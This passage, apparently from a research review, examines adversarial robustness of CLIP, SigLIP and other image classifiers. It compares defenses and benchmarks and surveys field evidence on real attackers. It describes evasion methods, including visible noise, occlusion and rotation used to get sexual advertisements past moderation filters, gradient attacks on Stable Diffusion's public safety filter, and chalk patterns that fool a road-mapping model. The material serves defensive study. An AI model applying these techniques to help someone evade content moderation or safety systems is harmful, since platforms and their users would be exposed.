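DINOv2-G, which learned from images without captions, did best. Zimmerli and colleagues credit the careful selection of its training images, but its size must matter too, because the smallest DINOv2 model, trained on the same images but with 23 million parameters instead of 1.14 billion, averaged 32.6%. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so it needs a classification layer trained on ImageNet's labels, while CLIP used only the class names. On artistic renditions, DINOv2-G lost more of its correct labels than nine of the 12 CLIP models did.

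In an earlier experiment, Xue and colleagues tuned hue and saturation shifts on MobileNet, but this seems to have gained the attacker little over picking a hue at random. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 lost 17.0% of its correct labels to a random hue, and the same kind of encoder lost about 13% of its accuracy to the tuned shifts, though the two measures differ slightly.

### Data or model size?

Zimmerli and colleagues fit the average success rate y, in percent, to the number of training images D and to the number of parameters M separately:

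$$y = 55.5-3.2\log_{10}D \qquad\text{and}\qquad y = 141.2-13.4\log_{10}M.$$

Ten times the data therefore goes with a success rate about 3.2 points lower, and ten times the parameters with one about 13.4 points lower. But D and M have a correlation of 0.59, because developers usually train larger models on more data. The formula for data therefore gives data some of the credit for model size. With both in one formula, the result is

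$$y = 137.7-0.46\log_{10}D-12.5\log_{10}M,$$

and ten times the data is worth less than half a point. Among these 36 models, one with ten times the data typically has about 1.6 times the parameters. By the joint formula, that extra size alone lowers the success rate by about 2.6 points, which is most of the original 3.2.

The joint formula may understate how much CLIP benefits from more data. The direct evidence is only two pairs of CLIP models, but the models in each pair are the same size and their data comes from the same source, so model size can't explain the differences. With ViT-L/14, going from 400 million to 2.5 billion MetaCLIP images lowered the average attack success rate from 27.1% to 24.3%. With ViT-B/32, going from about 400 million to 2 billion LAION images lowered it from 41.9% to 40.2%. Scaled to a tenfold increase in data, these drops are 3.5 and 2.5 points.

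Zimmerli and colleagues write that most CLIP models do worse than the amount of their training data would predict, and suggest that the low quality of web data is the reason. Their own figures fit encoder size better as an explanation. By the formula for data alone, only five of the 12 CLIP models do worse than predicted. All five have the smaller "base" encoders, and all seven models with larger encoders do better.

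The choice of training data seems to affect which changes a model can handle. Apple trained a ViT-L/14 on DFN-2B, 2 billion image–text pairs that another network had filtered for quality. This model lost 10.8% of labels to random hues, compared with 14.5% for the ViT-L/14 trained on MetaCLIP's 2.5 billion images, but it lost more to the strongest circle mask, 87.7% compared with 77.3%. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the filter removed photos of partly hidden objects.

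### Learning to see through a mask

To check that the masks leave objects recognizable, Zimmerli and colleagues tested six people on the polygon mask that fooled models most often. Each person labeled 25 photos per opacity, choosing from ten easily distinguished classes. The models chose from the same ten. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| | No mask | Opacity 64 of 255 | Opacity 96 | Opacity 128 |
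|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, average | 100.0 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 93.3 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on masks | 99.9 | 99.1 | 97.4 | 87.2 |
| DINOv2-B | 100.0 | 99.3 | 95.8 | 86.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.3 | 96.3 | 87.4 | 69.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.9 | 89.3 | 52.1 | 26.2 |

At the highest opacity, CLIP mislabeled almost a third of the photos, while people were right more than 93% of the time. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that people are more robust than every model, but their results clearly support this only at the highest opacity. At the two lower opacities, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 scored slightly higher than people, though the differences are too small to mean much with so few photos.

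Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of ResNet-50 for three more passes through ImageNet, adding a faint mask to half of the photos. They trained one copy with one mask shape in one color scheme, another with the same shape in two color schemes, and the third with random shapes in the same two color schemes. All three then performed well on stronger masks, rotated masks and shapes not used in their training. On a grid of 20-sided polygons, for example, they lost less than 16% of their correct labels, compared with 46.8% for the original ResNet-50. Accuracy on ordinary photos fell from 80% to between 75% and 77%.

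The protection did not carry over well to new colors. The copy trained on one color scheme was much more vulnerable to the others, and all three copies did worse on a scheme that none of them had seen. More varied training helped somewhat, since the copy trained on random shapes and two color schemes did best on masks with both new shapes and new colors. An attacker who knows which alterations a defender trained on can therefore look for a different kind.

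### Perceptual adversarial training

One way to cover more kinds of change is to limit how different an image looks instead of how far its pixels move. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, train a classifier against any change within a fixed LPIPS distance. Let h(x) be a network's internal activations for image x, scaled so that large layers don't dominate. The distance and the training objective are

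$$d(x',x)=\|h(x')-h(x)\|_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_f\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{d(x',x)\le\epsilon}L_{ce}(f(x'),y)\right].$$

This is ordinary adversarial training with a limit on LPIPS distance instead of pixel changes. The inner search is harder because there is no simple way to bring an image back within the LPIPS limit, as there is with pixel values. Laidlaw and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the loss that is zero inside the limit and grows outside it, as Instruct2Attack later did. The network that measures the distance can be either a separate AlexNet or the classifier being trained.

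They tested ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, using five attacks that perceptual training had not included. Two change pixels under different budgets, one alters the compressed data of a JPEG file, and the others are stAdv, which warps outlines, and ReColorAdv, which maps each color to a new one. In the table, "all five" is the share of images that a model labels correctly under every one of these attacks, and the last column is an attack within an LPIPS limit. The accuracies, in percent, were:

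| Training | No attack | Warping | Recoloring | All five | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity pixel attacks | 81.7 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 pixel attacks | 75.3 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| Recoloring only | 90.1 | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Perceptual | 72.6 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

Training on recoloring protects a model against recoloring but almost no other attack. Perceptual training protects less against recoloring but gives some protection against all five attacks. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered photos by 16.5 points, and an attack that uses the whole LPIPS limit still reduces the model's accuracy to 2.4%.

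The LPIPS limit is meant to keep changes hard to notice, so it excludes a red car repainted blue. To test whether LPIPS distance matches what people notice, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original and an altered photo for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across attacks and strengths, the average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. That figure applies to small changes, and automatic measures agreed far less with people's judgments of the larger edits that Fazlija and colleagues tested. A much larger LPIPS limit would allow a repainted car, but also many images in which the object had become something else, and training on those would teach the classifier wrong labels.

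### Attacks that the training left out

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, for this kind of generalization. Each of its attacks is a formula A(x, δ) that alters image x according to adjustable settings δ. The attacker follows the model's gradient to find the worst δ within a limit. One attack overlays rings like wood grain, for example, and another adjusts the brightness of individual snowflakes. The score, UA2, is the average accuracy under eight such attacks, and defenders may not train on any of them. Scores in the later version of the benchmark, which includes newer models, were:

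| Model | Trained against pixel attacks? | Accuracy, no attack (%) | UA2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 76.1 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 54.5 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50 | L2 | 56.1 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | No | 87.3 | 19.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | L-infinity, 4/255 | 76.8 | 25.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | No | 86.1 | 27.7 |

Pixel training helps against unfamiliar attacks, as it had helped ImageNet classifiers against fog and warping. But the best model in the table had no pixel training, and ConvNeXt-V2-large beat the pixel-trained ResNets even though a 4/255 pixel attack reduced its accuracy to zero. On a 100-class version of the benchmark, perceptual training raised the score from 22.6% to 26.2%, and adding a penalty on large variations in the network's high-level features raised it to 29.5%.

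The benchmark also allows a cleaner test of model size. ConvNeXt-V2 scored 9.8% with 28.6 million parameters, 14.9% with 89 million and 19.1% with 198 million. These attacks use the model's gradients, so a larger model can have an advantage even when the attacker tunes the change to it. But the previous version of ConvNeXt, which lacks V2's self-supervised pretraining and extra normalization layer, scored only 10.6% with 198 million parameters. When Ruan and colleagues searched for poses that fool OpenCLIP, accuracy fell about as much with the largest encoder as with the smallest.

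Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments used ResNet-50, and Kaufmann and colleagues' main results include no CLIP model, so neither shows how CLIP would do. ImageNet-UA would be easy to run on CLIP, since its attacks need only a loss and a gradient. Perceptual training could also work with FARE's objective, by replacing the pixel limit with an LPIPS limit:

$$\min_\phi \sum_i \max_{d(z,x_i)\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{org}(x_i)\big\|_2^2.$$

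If the limit is large, making CLIP resistant to recoloring would also take away some of its ability to recognize color, a problem that classifiers with a fixed list of classes don't have. If the encoder must give a blue car the same vector as a red one, a user can no longer search for "a photo of a red car".

### Training on generated failures

A defender could also generate pictures with a diffusion model, keep those that CLIP mislabels and train on them with the right labels. After auditing 22 models, Jia and colleagues recommend more diverse and semantically challenging training data, but they don't test whether it would work. Hu and colleagues describe their picture generator, InSUR, as a way to find a model's errors automatically, which would cover the steps before training.

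Two experiments come close to training on pictures that models misclassify, but both used ordinary generated pictures. In the ImageNet-D study, extra training on generated pictures helped greatly with other pictures from the same generator, but on real photos it was hardly better than extra training on ImageNet photos. Kaufmann and colleagues evaluated CIFAR-10 classifiers whose training against pixel attacks used a set of diffusion-generated pictures a thousand times the size of the original dataset. These classifiers averaged 51.5% accuracy under unfamiliar attacks, compared with 41.5% for classifiers trained on the original photos. They were also trained with half the pixel budget, so the data may not account for the whole gain.

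Neither experiment shows whether training on failures would help CLIP with other generators or with real photos. The masks give some reason for doubt, because ResNet-50 learned to ignore the colors it had trained on but remained vulnerable to new ones. CLIP could likewise learn the style of one generator. A convincing test would train CLIP on failures from one generator, then evaluate it on pictures from another generator and on real photos of the same kinds of scenes. It would also need a comparison model trained on the same number of ordinary pictures from the first generator, since any extra data might help.

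Failures are also riskier to train on than ordinary pictures, because more of them show the wrong object. If the generator draws a tow truck when the prompt asks for a fire engine, the picture enters the training set with the wrong label. People would have to check the labels, as workers did for the 4,835 pictures in ImageNet-D, and training normally takes far more pictures than that.

### Why SigLIP2 does better

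SigLIP2 had the best overall results in Jia and colleagues' audit. They suggest that more diverse or better-targeted training data explains this. That is possible, but SigLIP2 differs from CLIP in much more than its data.

Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, describe the training. The data comes from WebLI, a collection of 10 billion images with 12 billion captions in 109 languages. (Zimmerli and colleagues list it as 22 billion images, apparently by adding the two.) CLIP's loss makes the captions in a batch compete for each image. SigLIP and SigLIP2 instead treat every possible pair of image and caption as a separate yes-or-no question: do they match? SigLIP2 also learns three further tasks:

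- A temporary text decoder writes captions, locates the part of the image that a phrase describes, and describes a given part.
- In the last fifth of training, the encoder sees small crops of an image and has to match what a slowly updated copy of itself computes from the whole image.
- During the same period, it has to predict that copy's features for hidden patches.

The smallest models go through another round of training on examples that a larger model helps to choose.

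Comparing CLIP with the original SigLIP separates some of these changes, because SigLIP already had the yes-or-no loss and the WebLI data but not the three extra tasks. Tschannen and colleagues give zero-shot accuracy for encoders of the same size (ViT-B/16) and image resolution:

| Model | ImageNet (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 68.3 | 55.3 |
| MetaCLIP | 72.4 | 60.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 74.7 | 62.3 |
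| SigLIP | 76.2 | 70.7 |
| SigLIP2 | 78.2 | 73.6 |

On ObjectNet's photos of objects in unusual positions and places, SigLIP2 scores 18.3 points higher than OpenAI's CLIP, and SigLIP scores 15.4 points higher. SigLIP2's extra training tasks therefore explain little of its lead with this encoder. They may explain more with the larger ViT-L encoders, where SigLIP2 beats SigLIP by 5.1 points. SigLIP changed both the data and the loss, which is based on yes-or-no decisions, so their effects can't be separated using this table. The table also covers only ordinary accuracy on difficult photos, not accuracy on photos altered to fool a model.

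Zimmerli and colleagues' comparison of the two generations under visible changes is less reliable. The average attack success rate was lower against SigLIP2 than against SigLIP, by 3.3 points for the large So400m encoder and 0.7 points for ViT-B/16. But in their setup, the large SigLIP2 model reached only 74.1% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photos, while Tschannen and colleagues report 84.1%. For the original SigLIP, the two papers differ by only 2.4 points. Text processing may explain the larger gap, since SigLIP2 learned from lower-case captions and many ImageNet class names contain capital letters. The success rate includes only photos that the model labels correctly before the attack, so a faulty setup would have changed which photos were tested. It could make SigLIP2 look more robust than it is by excluding hard photos, or less robust by weakening the matches between photos and prompts.

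To find the cause, researchers would have to train encoders of the same size on the same images, add one of SigLIP2's changes at a time, and run the same attacks on each version. Audits of finished models can't isolate the cause because those models differ in data, loss, size and resolution at once.

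## What do people who attack image classifiers actually do?

Most documented attackers make simple, visible changes to an image and try many versions until the classifier misses one. In the main field study, researchers found more than 4,000 altered images on two Chinese social networks in 2018, but none had the nearly invisible changes that most CLIP defenses are built to stop. There seems to be no documented case of a real attacker using a diffusion model guided by a classifier's gradient. But the evidence is limited, because the social media study predates CLIP, most of the rest concerns phishing and spam, and unnoticed attacks would not appear in any of it.

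### The case against small pixel budgets

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to change a given image undetectably, and couldn't find one. A subtle change can help an attacker deny the attack or keep it going longer. But an attacker who can't make a subtle change can usually make a larger one or start from a different picture.

They also considered the examples defense papers give as motivation. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which works on every model and takes no knowledge of machine learning. A driver who alters a license plate to confuse a traffic camera gains little if a person then reviews the photo. Real attackers evade copyright filters by cropping a pay-per-view boxing match or filming it off a television screen, and viewers put up with the result because they want to see the fight.

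They also argue that a defense that lowers accuracy on ordinary images makes what they call the test set attack easier. In this attack, the attacker submits unaltered images and hopes for an error. The FARE encoder trained at 2/255, for example, mislabels 33.0% of unaltered photos from datasets other than ImageNet, compared with 26.9% for the original CLIP, so a randomly chosen photo from those datasets is about 23% more likely to be mislabeled.

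Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defense for handwritten digits at the time, which nobody had broken within its pixel budget. When they changed only the background around each digit, the defended model's accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It needed no access to the model's weights and took a median of six tries to cause an error.

### The case for them

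Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, takes a partly different view in it. He and others introduced the pixel budget as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and they hoped its solutions would carry over to harder problems. Goodfellow still considers such work useful basic research, although the paper acknowledges that the solutions had not carried over by 2018.

A stronger defense of the budget is that it sets a minimum standard. An attacker who may change an image in any way that leaves the object recognizable may also change it by 4/255. So a model that fails against an attacker limited to 4/255 can't be robust against this freer attacker, if both have the same access. The argument is sound, and the test avoids disputes over whether an edited picture still shows the original object.

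Passing the test proves much less. Robust CLIP does well on it but still fails against patches, and the pixel-robust ImageNet classifiers failed against Instruct2Attack. The budget is a reasonable first test, but it shouldn't be the basis for choosing which model to deploy.

For that decision, it matters how often attackers appear. Let p be the share of incoming images that are attacks, $\Delta_c$ the accuracy that a defense loses on clean images and $\Delta_a$ the accuracy it gains on attacked ones. The defended model makes fewer errors overall if

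$$p > \frac{\Delta_c}{\Delta_c+\Delta_a}.$$

On the datasets other than ImageNet, FARE trained at 2/255 loses 6.1 points on clean images and gains 43.1 under attacks of that size. It is the better choice if more than about 12% of images are such attacks. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for a different defense, with a threshold of 7.1%. The threshold is lower if an error caused by an attacker does more harm than an ordinary one. But if attackers use a method that the defense doesn't stop, $\Delta_a$ is zero and no share of attacks makes the defense the better choice.

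Since 2018, at least one use has come close to requiring invisible changes. People who use methods such as CloakDiff to alter their own photos and mislead chatbots presumably still want friends to see the same picture.

### Altered images on two social networks

*Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) provides the most detailed evidence on images. It studied sexual images with advertisements on Baidu Tieba, a large Chinese forum, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging site. Both sites ban such content, so advertisers alter the images to get them past automatic filters. Yuan and colleagues collected 4,042,698 images between March and August 2018. Their tool, Malèna, looked for images with text or a QR code, found the people in them and checked each person separately for explicit content. It then ran four widely available detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and counted an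 image if it got past at least one of them.

The tool found 4,353 such images, about one in 930. Nearly half (48.9%) had visible noise, 34.8% had something covering part of the picture, 24.9% were rotated and 19.0% were blurred. Color changes (3.7%) and overlaid textures (3.0%) were rare. Many images combined several techniques. Viewers could easily see all these changes and could still tell what the picture showed.

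Of these images, 35.6% got past all four detectors, and the best detector caught 39.7%. These figures make the detectors look worse than they were, because the study left out every image that all four had caught.

The total is also hard to judge. In a test on 250 altered advertisements and 250 other images, Malèna wrongly flagged 21 of the other images. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 340,000 images in the full collection. Either the other images in the test were unusually confusing, or people removed false alarms from the final count.

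Yuan and colleagues then searched the images they had found for any that looked almost unaltered but had passed all four detectors, and found none. To check that Malèna could have caught such images, they made 200 with a standard gradient attack on Yahoo's detector, and Malèna caught 196. This is good evidence that the advertisers weren't using invisible changes that worked on all four detectors. It is weaker evidence against invisible changes aimed at a single detector, because pixel attacks often fail to transfer and the search covered only images that passed all four.

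The advertisers relied on volume. In the largest campaign, 1,238 of 1,325 images were altered versions of the same picture. Another image was posted 4,171 times from 251 accounts. By the end of August, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts involved. But many of the accounts that posted such images on the two sites were stolen, so losing one did the advertiser little harm.

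The problem may be worse where censorship is strict. Yuan and colleagues found six such images among about 80,000 in a smaller check of popular Twitter posts. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for an image moderation system in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether evaders have adopted newer tools.

### Phishing, spam and the cost of a person's time

People who attack other systems also prefer simple methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue this from three industry cases. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example. Next, they obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing pages, which are fake pages that steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about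 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found simple tricks that had been known for decades.

An attacker with good gradients could make the detector confidently wrong about a page, and this sample would miss that page because it contains only uncertain cases. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out real attackers computing gradients, which may happen without anyone having been able to show it.

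*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) describes a manual analysis of 6,000 detection failures, which also found that attackers often used relatively simple strategies. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same claim about attacks on systems that detect network intrusions, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues and adds no new field data.

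The second industry case shows why gradients may be of little use even to a skilled attacker. Facebook's spam filter has four layers, which mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that depend on many attempts, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning helps most. The filter's response is also delayed, so a spammer may not know which action triggered it. An attacker with a perfect adversarial example for one model would still have to get past the rest of the filter.

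The third case is a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than special algorithms. Research papers usually measure an attack's effort in queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and only three gave a cost in money.

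A phishing page has to fool its human victim as well as the detector, unlike an illicit advertisement, whose audience knows what it is looking at. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed 126 people phishing pages that had evaded a real detector. Some pages fooled most participants, but others were easy to spot.

### When the website alters the image

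With image CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to keep out bots, the website defends itself by altering the images, and the attacker runs the classifier. The site doesn't need to hide the changes, but people must still be able to solve the puzzle. *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a trade-off between security and usability that limits how far a site can distort its images.

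For *Seeing Through the Mask*, Jabary, Kuzhagaliyev and colleagues (2024) collected and labeled 1,600 images from hCaptcha, a service that overlays some of its pictures with masks, which are patterns of shapes. A CLIP-style model, EVA01-g-14, classified 94.39% of the images correctly. If a puzzle required nine correct answers and the errors were independent, the model would solve it about 59% of the time, and a bot that fails can try again. The masks used at the time were therefore a weak barrier to this kind of model.

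Jabary and colleagues report that the images the models got wrong had both visible shapes and imperceptible pixel changes. If so, hCaptcha uses small pixel changes in practice, although the paper doesn't explain how they identified those changes. In their own experiments, adding a pixel attack to the masks generally lowered a score that rewarded both fooling the model and preserving the picture. Without a pixel attack, their strongest masks cut the accuracy of several models by more than 50 points, but they didn't test whether people could still solve the puzzles.

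The order of moves also matters. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker must commit first, because the defender can collect examples and train on them. A bot's owner can do this with each new mask. The site can then change the mask's colors, and the ResNet-50 fine-tuned on masks handled color changes poorly. Moderators and advertisers take turns in the same way.

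### Conditions that someone has to rebuild

A physical attacker has to change the scene in front of the camera instead of uploading an edited file, and the change has to work from different distances and angles. This rules out most diffusion edits as they stand, because an attacker can't repaint every surface in a street to match a generated picture.

*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the diffusion model only to search for attacks. The target is MapTR, rather than CLIP. MapTR draws a map of lane dividers and road edges from a car's cameras. The method, MIRAGE, inverts the camera images into latents, as ACA does, and uses MapTR's gradient to find nearby latents that cause errors. A second network keeps the road layout fixed, and CLIP's text encoder helps steer the changes toward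 things like shadows or wet asphalt. The attacker would then reproduce the important part of the result on a real road.

On generated images, MIRAGE removed 57.7% of the road boundaries that MapTR had detected, compared with 72.0% for a pixel attack. A simple filter that smooths out isolated pixels restored 80.7% of the detections lost to the pixel attack but only 35.7% of those lost to MIRAGE. Wang and colleagues argue that broad, soft patterns also survive crude copying, which matters more for a physical attack.

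They tested this on a private university road. They filmed the road from the roof of a car, ran the search on a frame of the video, and had two people trace the rough outlines of the resulting patterns in sidewalk chalk. When they filmed the road again, MapTR missed a lane divider it had detected before. With a second pattern, it detected a pedestrian crossing that didn't exist.

This is a demonstration more than a measurement. Nobody drew random chalk patterns for comparison, so any large drawing on the road might have had the same effect. The time of day had also changed. MapTR missed at least one boundary or divider in 97.5% of 6,008 samples without an attack, so a different result on a second pass is weak evidence.

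For CLIP, the better evidence comes from Ruan and colleagues' test of unusual poses with real objects. About half of the digital attack's effect disappeared, even though a pose is easier to reproduce than a pattern of shadows.

### How the attackers differ, and where CLIP fits

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, classify diffusion attacks by what the attacker knows, how many queries they may make and how they can reach the target. The field evidence suggests adding the attacker's costs and how natural the image has to look:

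| Attacker | Access to the model | Cost | Tries | How the image must look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person evading moderation | Often only whether a post stays up | Ordinary photo editing | Many, while accounts last | Viewers must understand it |
| CAPTCHA site | None to the bot's model | Very low once the mask exists | A new mask at any time | Visitors must be able to solve it |
| Diffusion attacker with gradients | The target's weights or a similar model | Expertise, plus seconds to minutes of computing per image | Unlimited on the attacker's own copy | Depends on the purpose |
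| Physical attacker | The same, for the search | Computing, materials and labor | Few | Nobody should remove it |

CLIP has uses in all four settings. The safety filter released with Stable Diffusion compares the CLIP vector of each generated picture with stored vectors for unwanted content. The filter's weights are public, so an attacker could use its gradient to craft an adversarial image. But anyone who runs the generator on their own computer can switch the filter off without needing one. If a social network used CLIP on its own servers, users would see only its decisions and could lose their accounts.

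In the CAPTCHA case, the bot uses CLIP, so CLIP's errors protect the website. The attacker with gradients is most realistic when a product uses an unmodified public CLIP encoder, as some image search tools and open chatbots such as LLaVA do. Even then, spending ACA's two minutes per photo makes sense only if the attacker needs one particular picture to work. The physical case applies to robots or cameras that use CLIP to find objects by name.

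### Which laboratory attacks resemble practice

The test that best matches the social media study would use visible noise, blur, rotation and objects covering part of the picture, and would let the attacker try many versions while seeing only the model's decision. Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 models on several of these changes and cite moderation as one motivation, but their attacks don't adapt to the model's outputs. Hosseini and Poovendran's color search adapts, with up to 1,000 tries per image, but color changes were rare in real attacks. A realistic test for CLIP would combine the changes Zimmerli and colleagues used with an adaptive search, and would limit the number of tries because platforms can ban accounts. It would also use moderation categories instead of ImageNet's.

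Collecting failures, as ImageNet-D does, also resembles what real attackers do, because it takes only a supply of pictures and a way to test them. It is more useful to an attacker who can use any picture with the right kind of content than to one who has to get a particular photo past the classifier.

If visible noise is still the most common trick, methods that remove noise may help more in practice than against diffusion edits. This is worth testing because researchers have mostly evaluated these defenses on pixel attacks that real evaders don't seem to use.

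For now, gradient-guided diffusion attacks such as ACA and Instruct2Attack are better seen as ways to find errors. Developers have the weights, the computing power and a reason to look for rare failures, and Wang and colleagues name developers among MIRAGE's intended users. A failure found this way may not matter outside the laboratory, but Wang and colleagues searched unaltered driving footage and found the same kinds of failure, for example under strong shadows. A developer could run a similar check on CLIP by photographing the object in the lighting, pose or setting identified in the search and seeing whether CLIP gives the same wrong label.
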